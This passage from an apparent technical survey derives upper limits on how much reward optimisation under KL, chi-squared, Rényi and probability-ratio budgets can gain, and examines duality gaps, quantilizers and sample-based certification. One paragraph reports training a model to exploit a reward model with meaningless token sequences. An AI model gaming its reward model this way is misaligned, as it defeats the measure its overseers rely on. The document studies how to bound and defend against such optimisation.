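Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show light tails on ordinary prompts, although the full distributions are often far from normal. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores from three reward models form a mixture of two normal distributions. Its plots show 1,024 responses per prompt, scored by TÜLU3-8B-RM. *BEACON* (2025) treats normality as a useful working assumption for Nemotron scores and attributes some departures to a few very low scores. Those don't threaten an upper limit, since a low reward adds almost nothing to Z(β). *Predicting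 and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that a normal curve fits the top 20% of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores in all nine additional examples it plots, although the full distributions are skewed and multi-peaked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) checks 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and finds that their scores need not be normal.

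The largest of these studies, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance, so they can make up most of the highest scores. For a mixture of two normal distributions, a valid σ in the square-root limit must be at least the larger of the two standard deviations, which will often be that of the incorrect answers.

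None of these samples extends far enough into the upper tail of the reward to certify a large budget. With a normal reward and a budget of 10 nats, the best policy's average reward is 4.5 standard deviations above the reference model's mean, a level the reference model exceeds about four times in a million responses. Ten thousand responses per prompt would usually contain none above that level.

Fitting a tail shape and extrapolating is also risky. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the standard method, which fits a shape parameter ξ to the values above a high threshold. A positive ξ means a power-law tail and therefore an infinite Z(β). The standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of values above the threshold. The top 1% of a 16,000-response sample contains 160 values, so the standard error is at least 0.08 when ξ ≥ 0.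 A true ξ of 0.15 could easily be mistaken for zero. Even ξ = 0 doesn't guarantee a finite Z(β), because the lognormal distribution has ξ = 0 and a heavy tail.

Optimisation can also find high scores that ordinary samples miss. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. This shows that light tails on ordinary responses are weak evidence about the scores an optimiser can find. It does not show that the limit is infinite, because those rewards came from the trained attacker, whereas Z(β) depends on the reference model.

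### Chi-squared and Rényi budgets

A different constraint can keep the limit finite when KL fails. The chi-squared divergence measures how much the probability ratio w = π/π0 varies under the reference model:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = E_π0[(w − 1)²].

Since w averages 1, the gain in expected reward equals E_π0[(w − 1)(r − μ)]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

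E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(χ² × variance of r under π0).

With a chi-squared budget, the limit depends on the ordinary variance of the reward. The same limit follows from weak duality if we give the budget a multiplier and choose the value that makes the upper bound smallest.

In the 0-or-1 example, a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the gain to 0.0995, which a policy that scores 1 with probability 0.1095 reaches. The best policy within 1 nat of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 12.2. For the power-law reward above, a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the gain to 0.866. This budget excludes all three policies in the table, whose chi-squared divergences are about 10⁵, 10⁸ and 10¹⁵. A large boost to a rare response raises chi-squared divergence much more than KL, because chi-squared uses the square of the ratio and KL uses only its logarithm.

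The chi-squared limit can be loose for large budgets because the proof doesn't use the fact that probabilities cannot be negative. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the exact optimum, in which the policy assigns zero probability to every response scoring below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they score above it.

They treat chi-squared as one member of a family, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α:

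D_α(π ‖ π0) = ln E_π0[w^α] / (α − 1).

KL is the limiting case as α approaches 1. At order 2 the divergence is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The divergence never falls as α rises, so the same number of nats is a stricter constraint at a higher order. The limit at order α is finite if the average of |r| raised to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. The power-law reward has finite averages for all powers below 3, so any order above 1.5 gives a finite limit.

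Zhang, Li and colleagues also prove an explicit limit on the gain for a range of reward tails, from normal to much heavier than exponential. The limit is finite, but too loose to be useful when the budget is small. For a normal reward with standard deviation 1, it is above 3.2 even when the budget is zero and the policy cannot gain anything.

The Rényi penalty also did better in their training experiments. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, which preserved their ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger second reward model rose and then collapsed, but with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it was much more stable. But they used β = 1 in every run, so the higher orders penalised any given policy at least as heavily as KL did, which may explain some of the stability.

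### A cap on the probability ratio, and quantilizers

The strictest member of the family caps the ratio itself, requiring π(y) ≤ Kπ0(y) for every response y. The limit then has a one-line proof. For any threshold t,

E_π[r] ≤ t + E_π[max(r − t, 0)] ≤ t + K E_π0[max(r − t, 0)].

The first step replaces r − t with zero wherever it is negative, and the second applies the cap. The best t is the score that the reference model exceeds with probability 1/K. With this t, the limit equals the average reward of the reference model's top 1/K of responses. In finance, this tail average is called the conditional value-at-risk.

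For the 0-or-1 reward with a cap of 20, t = 0 gives a limit of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and t = 0.5 gives 0.6. A policy can reach 0.2 by multiplying the probability of the rewarded responses by 20, so that limit is exact. The cap also implies a KL of at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, but using only this KL bound gives a limit of 0.768. For the power-law reward, the same cap limits the expected reward to 4.07.

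A quantilizer, proposed as an alternative to full optimisation, samples from the top fraction q of the reference model's responses, ranked by score, instead of seeking the single best one. Its probability ratio never exceeds 1/q, and it achieves the highest expected reward under that cap. With q = 0.05 in the example, the top 5% contains the 1% of responses that score 1 and another 4% that score 0, so the expected reward is 0.2.

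The cap also limits the probability of any behaviour that the reward model fails to measure. Under a cap of 20, a kind of harmful response with a reference probability of 0.005 can reach a probability of at most 0.1, whatever the reward. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, it can reach 0.304.

When the ranking has no ties at the cutoff, a quantilizer's KL is exactly ln(1/q), so the square-root limit is σ√(2 ln(1/q)). Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, derive the same formula in another setting, for the expected reward given an event of probability q. For a normal reward with σ = 1 and q = 0.05, the formula gives 2.45, while the exact average of the top 5% is 2.06.

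The cap is hard to check on a trained network. Anyone with access to both models can compute the ratio for a given response, but the cap must hold for every response, including those no one has sampled. A quantilizer satisfies the cap by construction.

### Divergence limits for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling also satisfies a cap by construction. It can return y only if at least one of its n draws is y, which happens with probability at most nπ0(y), so the ratio of its probability of returning y to π0(y) never exceeds n.

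To derive upper limits on the other divergences between the best-of-n policy and the reference model, Mroueh converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. Under the reference model u is uniform, and the highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between these two distributions is a simple integral. It is an upper limit on the divergence between the two policies because converting percentiles back into responses cannot increase the divergence.

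| Divergence of best-of-n from the reference model | Upper limit | Value at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 2.05 |
| KL with the policies swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 16.0 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 9.26 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.811 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 1.15 |
| Rényi, order α | ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 2.33 at α = 2 |
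| Largest probability ratio | n | 20 |

Combining each row with the matching limit on reward gives a limit on expected reward. The next table shows these limits for best-of-20 with three of the rewards used above.

| Reward under the reference model | Actual best-of-20 average | Limit from KL | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from the ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.182 | 0.590 | 0.313 | 0.200 |
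| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 3.04 | 2.06 |
| Power law, exceeding x with probability x⁻³ | 3.70 | infinite | 4.13 | 4.07 |

The KL constraint gives the tightest limit for the normal reward, and the ratio cap gives the tightest limit for the other two. Every finite entry is a valid limit, so an auditor can compute several and keep the lowest.

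## Proof: what non-convexity changes when the dual is taken over network weights

The closed formula gives the inner maximum over all response distributions, so it does not involve network weights. Training code, however, searches over weights, and several papers also define the dual function over weights. This can cause two problems. The duality gap may be positive, in which case the upper limit is still valid but loose. The search for the inner maximum may also stop at a poor solution, and the value it returns may then not be an upper limit.

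### Three policies and one cost limit

Suppose one response scores 1 for reward and 1 for cost (harmfulness, for example), and another scores 0 for both. A policy that gives the first response with probability p has an expected reward of p and an expected cost of p. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5, and the network can express only three policies: a cautious one with p = 0, a moderate one with p = 0.4 and an aggressive one with p = 1. The moderate policy is the best permitted one, so the constrained optimum is 0.4.

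With a multiplier λ on the cost limit, the Lagrangian is the reward plus λ(0.5 − cost).

| λ | Cautious | Moderate | Aggressive | Dual value (the largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 |

The lowest dual value is 0.5, at λ = 1. It is a valid upper limit, but it exceeds the optimum by 0.1. A lottery that runs the cautious policy half the time and the aggressive policy otherwise has an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. If the developer may use lotteries, the optimum rises to 0.5 and the gap disappears. The lottery respects the cost limit only on average, since half of the users get a policy with a cost of 1.

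All three policies tie at λ = 1, so a developer who solves the dual problem exactly still cannot tell from the solution which one to deploy, and one of the three breaks the cost limit.

Suppose an optimiser working at λ = 0.2 starts from the cautious policy and never leaves it. It returns 0.1, but the true dual value is 0.9. The 0.1 is not an upper limit, because the moderate policy is permitted and earns 0.4.

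Adjusting the multiplier λ widens the gap between the reported value and the true dual value. The usual update lowers λ when the policy is under its cost limit, and the cautious policy is under it by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, λ falls from 0.2 to 0 in four updates. The reported value falls from 0.1 to 0, while the true dual value rises from 0.9 to 1.

The error is hard to spot in a training log. The Lagrangian at a permitted policy is never below that policy's own reward, so the reported value always looks consistent with the policy that produced it. Suppose the optimiser instead returned the moderate policy at every λ. It would report 0.4 + 0.1λ, which is lowest at λ = 0. The log would then show 0.4 as both the lower limit and the supposed upper limit. An engineer could easily conclude that strong duality holds, although the gap is 0.1 and the true dual value at λ = 0 is 1.

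### Why the gap is zero over all policies

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case that the gap is small. It studies an agent that maximises a discounted total of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, while keeping several other discounted totals above set thresholds. Theorem 1 shows that strong duality holds over all policies if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly.

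This is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose one policy always writes "thank" then "you", another always writes "muchas" then "gracias", and both choose the second word regardless of the first. A correct phrase earns 1, so both policies earn 1. A policy that averages their word probabilities at every step mixes the languages half the time and earns 0.5.

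The proof avoids this difficulty by describing a policy in another way:

1. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.
2. Every discounted total is linear in the occupancy measure. It is the average reward under that measure, divided by 1 − γ.
3. The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. In each state, this policy weights the two original policies by how often each one gets there.
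4. So if two settings of the thresholds allow rewards of V₁ and V₂, the midpoint setting allows at least (V₁ + V₂)/2. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the thresholds. Together with strict feasibility, this implies a zero gap.

In the phrase example, only the first policy reaches the state after "thank", so the policy from step 3 always continues with "you" and earns 1.

Step 4 fails for the three-policy network. Its best reward is 0 at a cost limit of 0, 0.4 at a limit of 0.5, and 1 at a limit of 1, so the reward at the middle limit is below 0.5, the average of the other two.

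To cover networks, Paternain and colleagues assume that for every policy, the network can express one that is close to it in every state. The absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities must sum to at most ν, the parametrisation gap. Let P be the optimum over all policies and D_θ* the lowest dual value over network weights. Their Theorem 2 then gives

P − (B₀ + B‖λ‖) ν/(1 − γ) ≤ D_θ* ≤ P.

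B₀ and B are the largest absolute values of the main reward and the constraint rewards, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem.

The printed error term is too small. The proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it converts occupancy measures into total reward, so the term should contain ν/(1 − γ)². Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips, γ is 0.99, and the network cannot lower the chance of a slip below 0.001 per step. Then ν is 0.002, and the best total reward falls from 100 to about 91. If no constraint binds, the printed term allows a fall of only 0.2, while the corrected term allows 20.

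The right-hand inequality needs no assumption about ν, because network policies are a subset of all policies. Let P_θ be the best permitted score among network policies. Weak duality over the weights adds P_θ ≤ D_θ*, so

P_θ ≤ D_θ* ≤ P.

The network's duality gap is therefore at most P − P_θ, the reward the developer loses by being restricted to the network. In the three-policy example, this bound is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which equals the gap. Theorem 2 alone does not bound the gap, because it compares D_θ* with P, not with P_θ.

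### The theorems for language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, a different paper from the two Zhang-led ones cited earlier, bound the network's own gap. Their objective is reward minus β times the KL divergence, and each constraint requires a second score to beat the reference model's by a set margin. They define ν over whole responses. For every policy there must be network weights that match it to within ν on every prompt, both in the summed difference of response probabilities and in KL from the reference model. With M as the largest absolute value of any reward or constraint score, their Theorem 1 is

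0 ≤ D_θ* − P_θ ≤ (M + β + M‖λ_ν‖) ν.

The argument has three steps:

1. Tighten every constraint by Mν and take the best policy of any kind. Some network policy is within ν of it. Switching to the network policy changes each constraint score by at most Mν, so that policy satisfies the original constraints.
2. The switch also lowers the objective by at most (M + β)ν. P_θ is therefore at least the tightened optimum minus (M + β)ν.
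3. Let λ_ν be the best multipliers for the tightened problem. The dual value of the original problem at λ_ν, taken over all policies, is the tightened optimum plus Mν‖λ_ν‖, and D_θ* cannot exceed it. Subtracting step 2 from step 3 gives the theorem.

The three-policy network is too coarse for this theorem to apply. A policy with p = 0.7 is 0.3 away from both p = 0.4 and p = 1, which gives a summed difference of ν = 0.6. Step 1 then requires a policy that is under the cost limit by more than 0.6, but even the cautious policy is under it by only 0.5. If the network can instead express every multiple of 0.04 from 0 to 1, the best permitted policy has p = 0.48, the lowest dual value is still 0.5, and the gap is 0.02. Now ν is 0.04, M is 1, the best multiplier is 1 and there is no KL penalty, so the theorem limits the gap to at most 0.08.

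A separate result in the paper, Lemma 3, compares the two dual functions at the same multipliers. Writing D for the dual over all policies and D_θ for the dual over weights,

0 ≤ D(λ) − D_θ(λ) ≤ (M + β + M‖λ‖) ν.

The distribution-space dual is thus never below the weight-space dual for any ν, so the size of ν affects only how loose the closed formula is as an upper limit for a network. Lemma 3 also improves the paper's Theorem 2, which allows D_θ* to exceed P by a multiple of ν. When strong duality holds over all policies, the lemma shows that D_θ* cannot exceed P, in agreement with Paternain and colleagues.

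A policy can violate its constraints even when the gap is small. Zhang and colleagues show that a policy trained at the optimal multipliers can violate them by an amount proportional to √ν, which shrinks much more slowly than ν. Their proof of Theorem 1 also claims that at least one policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is permitted. This is true with one constraint but can fail with two. For example, if the only two maximisers have slacks of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the average slack is zero in both constraints but neither policy is permitted. The bound on the gap still holds because the three steps above do not use this claim.

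### Testing the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues argue that ν is small because large transformers are universal approximators and aligned models stay close to the reference model in practice. Neither argument gives a value for ν. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate a given function, but a developer's network has a fixed size. Training usually finds policies close to the reference model, but the assumption covers every policy.

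Taken literally, the assumption fails for a large enough set of prompts. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has about 2^(1.1 × 10¹¹) possible settings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.3 × 10¹³ prompts of three tokens. There are 2^(3.3 × 10¹³) policies that always answer each of these prompts with one of two fixed responses, far more than the model has settings. Two such policies have a summed difference of 2 on any prompt where they disagree, so no single setting can be less than 1 away from both. Some of these policies therefore have no network policy less than 1 away, and ν is at least 1. Step 1 would then require an average constraint score above M, which is impossible.

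The proof would work with a much weaker assumption, that closeness holds on average over prompts for a few reweighted versions of the reference model. This is more plausible but still demanding. To reproduce a reweighted model token by token, a network has to predict the average of the exponentiated score over all possible continuations. Small errors also add up across tokens. If the summed absolute difference in probabilities is 0.001 for each token, it can reach about 0.5 for the distribution over 512-token responses. Under the weaker assumption, someone would have to measure ν empirically.

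Paternain and colleagues raise a related objection to their Theorem 2, which is that many policy networks in reinforcement learning output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate arbitrary policies. A language model avoids that restriction because it outputs a probability for every next token. The paper also states that its theorems do not guarantee a zero gap under a constraint on divergence. However, KL is convex in the distribution over whole responses, so the gap is zero when optimising over all policies, as in the plain KL-budget problem.

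Strict feasibility is easier to check, because one policy that strictly satisfies every constraint is enough. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) train models to forget chosen data while limiting the loss on data they should retain. They set this limit above the reference model's loss, so the reference model satisfies it strictly. They concede that strong duality may fail when optimising over network weights, but rely on modern models being expressive enough.

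Strict feasibility also controls the multipliers in the error terms. Suppose some policy satisfies every tightened constraint with ξ to spare. Its Lagrangian is at least its objective plus ξ‖λ‖, and it cannot exceed the tightened optimum when λ is optimal. Therefore

‖λ_ν‖ ≤ (tightened optimum − that policy's objective)/ξ.

When ξ is small, the multipliers can be very large. Paternain and colleagues note that if no policy meets the tightened constraints, the multipliers become infinite, and so does the error term.

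In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) train language models to turn questions into database queries and restate the theorem of Zhang and colleagues for this task. The reward is 1 for a query that returns the right result and 0 otherwise. Five constraints each require a property, such as correct format, in at least 95% of responses. A policy can exceed a 95% requirement by at most 0.05, so strict feasibility requires ν to be below 0.05.

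Even then, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If ν is 0.04, at most 0.01 of slack remains after tightening. If we ignore the KL penalty, the multipliers can then sum to as much as 100 and the bound on the gap can reach 4, although the reward never exceeds 1. If ν is 0.004 and some policy always satisfies all five properties, the bound is at most about 0.09. Chen and colleagues assume that ν exists but give no value for it, so their theorem gives no numerical bound on the gap for their models.

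### The unknown optimisation error

Everything so far concerns the true weight-space dual, which requires the global maximum of the Lagrangian over weights. Paternain and colleagues allow for imperfect training in their Assumption 1, which states that, for some δ > 0, training at every λ finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the global maximum.

This δ enters the analysis through the multiplier update. The slack of the true maximiser gives a slope of the dual function, but the code can only use the slack of the policy it found. Call that policy π, and let λ* be the best multiplier. The assumption gives D_θ(λ) ≤ L(π, λ) + δ, and the definition of a maximum gives D_θ(λ*) ≥ L(π, λ*). Subtracting,

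D_θ(λ) − D_θ(λ*) ≤ (λ − λ*) × slack of π + δ.

The update therefore still moves λ towards λ* whenever the dual value is well above its minimum, but it can stall once the excess is comparable to δ. Theorem 3 follows by adding up the progress over many updates. With a step size η, a constant B that bounds the squared slacks and a chosen tolerance κ, the algorithm reaches a multiplier λ_K with

D_θ(λ_K) ≤ P + ηB/2 + δ + κ.

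It takes at most ‖λ₀ − λ*‖²/(2ηκ) updates from the starting multiplier λ₀.

The left-hand side is the true dual value at λ_K, which the code never computes. It computes the Lagrangian of the policy it found, which can be lower by as much as δ. The reported value plus δ is a valid upper limit for every permitted network policy, but under Assumption 1 we know only that δ exists, so the sum can't serve as a certificate until someone finds a numerical value for δ.

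In the three-policy example at λ = 0.2, the optimiser that reports 0.1 has an error of 0.8, and adding 0.8 gives the true dual value of 0.9. An auditor who doesn't know the error can still bound it, because rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The Lagrangian is then at most 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the error is at most 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. Adding this bound to the reported 0.1 gives a limit of 1.1, which doesn't depend on the reported value and is looser than the obvious limit of 1.

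The assumption can also fail outright, because the same δ must bound the error at every λ. The optimiser that always returns the moderate policy has an error of 0.4λ − 0.4 for λ above 1. This error is 3.6 at λ = 10 and grows without limit as λ increases, so no finite δ works, even though this optimiser always returns the best permitted policy. A certificate needs an error bound at only one λ.

Zhang and colleagues include the same unknown in an appendix, as an approximation error ε_app in each round of policy training. Their bound on the best dual value contains ε_app in the same place and again applies to the true dual value. After a warm-up period, Entesari and colleagues take a single gradient step on the weights for each multiplier update, so their inner maximisation is even more approximate. Paternain and colleagues could find the inner maximum exactly for a small gridworld with a shortest-path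 algorithm, but no comparable method exists for the weights of a large transformer.

An expressive network does not make δ small. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a toy problem with one prompt and two responses, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the first response with probability 0.3, the policy must not exceed that probability, and β is 0.05. One parameter is enough to express every policy that gives both responses some probability, so ν is effectively zero. The optimum is the reference model, with a value of 0.3. Yet standard training, which updates the policy and the multiplier together, keeps oscillating instead of converging.

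A Lagrangian value measured during such training can be far below the true dual value. For instance, with a probability of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it is 0.194, which is less than the reference model achieves. The closed formula gives a true dual value of 0.590 at the same λ.

The difference between those two numbers, 0.396, is also the key to bounding δ. When the objective contains a KL penalty, the proof of the closed formula shows that

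D(λ) − L(π, λ) = β KL(π ‖ π_λ),

where π_λ is the reweighted reference model at multiplier λ. This difference includes both the optimisation error at λ and whatever the network loses by being unable to express π_λ. It is therefore an upper limit on the optimisation error, and an auditor can compute it from D(λ) and the Lagrangian of the trained policy. But adding it to the reported value simply gives D(λ). An auditor who can compute the distribution-space dual has no need of the weight-space value.

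### Many separate decisions

The duality gap can be small even if the network cannot approximate every policy. Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, stress that, apart from regularity conditions, strong duality needs only the set of achievable objective and constraint values to be convex. With one cost limit, this set lies in a plane, however many weights the network has. The three-policy network has a gap because its set consists of three isolated points. A network that could reach every point on the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have no gap, even if the objective and constraint were highly non-convex in its weights.

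The Shapley–Folkman lemma explains why such sets become nearly convex when a problem consists of many separate decisions. According to *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017), Shapley and Folkman derived it in private communications and Starr first published it in 1969. Each decision has its own set of points, and the lemma concerns the sums that use one point from each set. Any point in the convex hull of these sums can be written as a sum with one term per decision, where at most d terms are weighted averages of points in their sets and the rest are original points. Here d is the dimension of the space.

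With m constraints and one objective, d is m + 1. The best solution with lotteries therefore needs to randomise in at most m + 1 decisions, however many there are. If ρ measures how far the worst term is from convex, a classical bound by Aubin and Ekeland limits the gap to (m + 1)ρ, or nρ if there are only n ≤ m terms. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) proves a smaller bound and shows that it is tight.

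Suppose the developer can choose separately between the cautious, moderate and aggressive policies for each of k prompts, with a limit of 0.5 on the average cost. The lowest dual upper bound on the total reward is 0.5k. With two prompts, the developer can be cautious on one and aggressive on the other, which gives a total reward of 1 and leaves no gap. With three, the best choice is to use each policy once, which gives a total reward of 1.4, compared with an upper bound of 1.5. The total gap is 0 for every even k and 0.1 for every odd k, so with 101 prompts the gap per prompt is below 0.001.

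Dey and Xu prove the stronger result that the total gap can vanish as the number of terms grows. Their proof requires smooth terms and some mild conditions, so it doesn't cover a choice among three fixed policies.

If the developer must use the same policy, chosen from the three, for every prompt, the gap per prompt stays at 0.1 however many prompts there are. A language model falls between this case and separate decisions for each prompt, because its weights are shared across prompts. A frozen model with a separately trained adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each of many tasks, all under one cost limit, would be closer to separate decisions. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* reports vanishing gaps for some non-convex problems with many tasks.

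Separate decisions also split the inner maximisation into smaller searches. If each prompt has only three options, an auditor can try them all. But when each task has its own adapter, every search is still non-convex, and the optimisation errors add up across tasks. The lemma does not provide a training method. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) notes that the proof of the classical gap bound shows that a solution achieving the bound exists, but does not construct one.

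### Exact convex reformulations of small networks

The non-convexity can be removed completely for some networks. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) does this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Training minimises the squared error on n examples plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Because this is a minimisation, the dual gives a lower limit on the loss.

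Each neuron is active on some training examples and inactive on the rest. For a fixed pattern of activity, a neuron's output is linear in its weights, and only finitely many patterns are possible. The convex program includes two weight vectors for each pattern, one for neurons that raise the network's output and one for neurons that lower it. It requires each vector to produce its assigned pattern and penalises the vector's length. The program has the same optimal value as ordinary training if the network has enough hidden neurons, and n + 1 always suffice. Its solution converts directly into optimal network weights.

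The extra neurons have the same effect as the lottery in the three-policy example. A wide enough network can already represent any weighted blend of neurons that the convex problem needs, so allowing blends adds nothing.

The dual of the convex program provides a certificate for a trained network. Pilanci and Ergen note that it bounds how far any solution, including one found by ordinary backpropagation, is from the global optimum. The difficulty is the amount of computation. If the data have rank r, roughly the number of independent input features, the number of patterns can grow like (n/r)^r. With 1,000 examples and 10 features, there can be about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. The running time is polynomial in the number of examples for a fixed rank, but exponential in the number of features. No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP.

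Pilanci and Ergen also solve a reduced program with a random sample of the patterns, and they find that it often trains better networks than backpropagation does. However, the reduced program does not certify a lower limit on the loss, because omitting patterns removes constraints from the dual problem and can let the dual value rise above the true minimum. An incomplete search over policies causes the same failure in reward maximisation.

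Depth adds further restrictions. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) proves that some standard networks with three or more layers have a positive duality gap, while networks with enough parallel branches have none if their activations are linear or ReLU. Whole branches in these networks play the role that single neurons play in shallow ones. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists exact convex reformulations for convolutional networks, transformers and multi-layer networks, which use a different penalty from the one for two-layer ReLU networks. It also describes exact algorithms for two-layer networks as often intractable in practice.

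Pilanci and Ergen's method does not cover reward maximisation, even for a shallow network, because it requires a loss that is convex in the network's output. A language model's outputs are logits, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. With two responses that score 0 and 1, the expected reward is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit of the response that scores 1 minus the logit of the other. This S-shaped curve is neither convex nor concave, so maximising expected reward is a non-convex problem in the outputs, in addition to the non-convexity that the hidden layer introduces.

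## Sampling: estimating the limit with a statistical guarantee

The formula βε + β ln Z(β) is exact, but an auditor has to estimate Z(β) by averaging exp(r/β) over n responses from the reference model. Although this average, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z(β), the limit calculated from it is too low on average, which is the unsafe direction for an upper limit.

### Why the estimated limit is too low

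The logarithm causes the bias. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so E[ln Ẑ] ≤ ln E[Ẑ] = ln Z.

In the earlier example, the reward is 0 or 1, and the reference model scores 1 with probability 0.01. With a budget of 1 nat and β = 0.25, the true limit is 0.357, and a permitted policy reaches it. Suppose the auditor draws 50 responses.

| Responses that score 1 | Probability | Estimated limit |
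|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.536 |
| 3 or more | 0.014 | 0.610 or higher |

The average estimate is 0.332, slightly below the true value. More seriously, about 60% of audits return 0.250, which is not an upper limit.

Adding more prompts makes this worse. If the auditor samples 50 responses to each of 1,000 such prompts and averages the estimates, the result is 0.332 with a standard error of about 0.003, so it is almost certain to be too low. Pooling the responses from all prompts before taking the logarithm avoids this, because the error then shrinks with the total number of responses. However, pooling gives the looser limit described earlier.

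Tuning β on the same sample adds another downward error, because the auditor picks the β at which the estimate happens to be lowest. When no sampled response scores 1, Ẑ equals 1 and the estimated limit is β. Minimising it drives β to zero, so the auditor would report that no permitted policy can earn any reward.

### Replacing the estimate with a confidence limit

Using a confidence limit on the success rate fixes the certificate. If the reference model scored 1 with probability p, 50 responses would contain no success with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.058, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 0.058. Putting this rate into the formula gives a limit of 0.604 at β = 0.25, and the best β, about 0.32, lowers it to 0.582. The auditor can safely choose β after seeing the sample because the same confidence limit on the success rate is used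 for every β.

The resulting limit is valid but much looser than 0.357. More data tightens it. With 5 successes in 500 responses, the limit is about 0.43, and with 50 in 5,000 it is about 0.38.

The same method works for other rewards with a known maximum M. Let s be the highest of n sampled scores. With 95% confidence, the reference model scores above s with probability at most about 3/n. Rounding every score up to either s or M can only raise Z, so the 0-or-1 calculation still gives a valid limit. Suppose M is 10 and the highest of 1,000 sampled scores is 2. A policy within 1 nat of the reference model can raise the probability of scoring above 2 to at most 0.272, so its expected reward is at most 2 + 8 × 0.272 ≈ 4.2.

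Any given certificate also requires a minimum number of samples. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, studies the related task of certifying from logged episodes that a new policy is better than the deployed one. A procedure is sound if it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ in every environment consistent with the logs. Wang proves that a sound procedure needs at least ln(1/δ)/K episodes on average, where K is the KL divergence from the true distribution of episodes to the nearest distribution under which the certificate would be false.

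The same argument applies to the 0-or-1 example. A limit of 0.5 at 1 nat is false if the success rate exceeds about 0.035. The divergence from a rate of 0.01 to a rate of 0.035 is 0.0128 nats per response, so certifying the limit with 95% confidence takes at least 230 responses on average. Certifying a limit of 0.4 takes at least 2,500.

An ordinary 95% guarantee no longer holds if an auditor keeps sampling until the limit looks low enough. Wang's procedure allows this because it works as a series of bets. It starts with one unit of wealth and certifies once its wealth reaches 1/δ. If the certificate would be false, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, however long the auditor continues.

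### Why the sample size grows like e^ε

Now suppose the auditor assumes nothing about the reward except its maximum, M. The number of samples then grows exponentially with the KL budget:

1. Take any reference model, however low its rewards. Alter it so that, with probability 1/N, it gives a response that scores M.
2. N samples from the altered model contain no such response with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2. These samples look exactly like samples from the original model.
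3. A policy that gives only responses scoring M has a KL of at most ln N from the altered model. If ε ≥ ln N, this policy is within budget and the true limit is M.
4. A method with error probability δ must therefore report at least M for the altered model, except with probability δ. Because of step 2, it reports less than M for the original model with probability at most 4δ.

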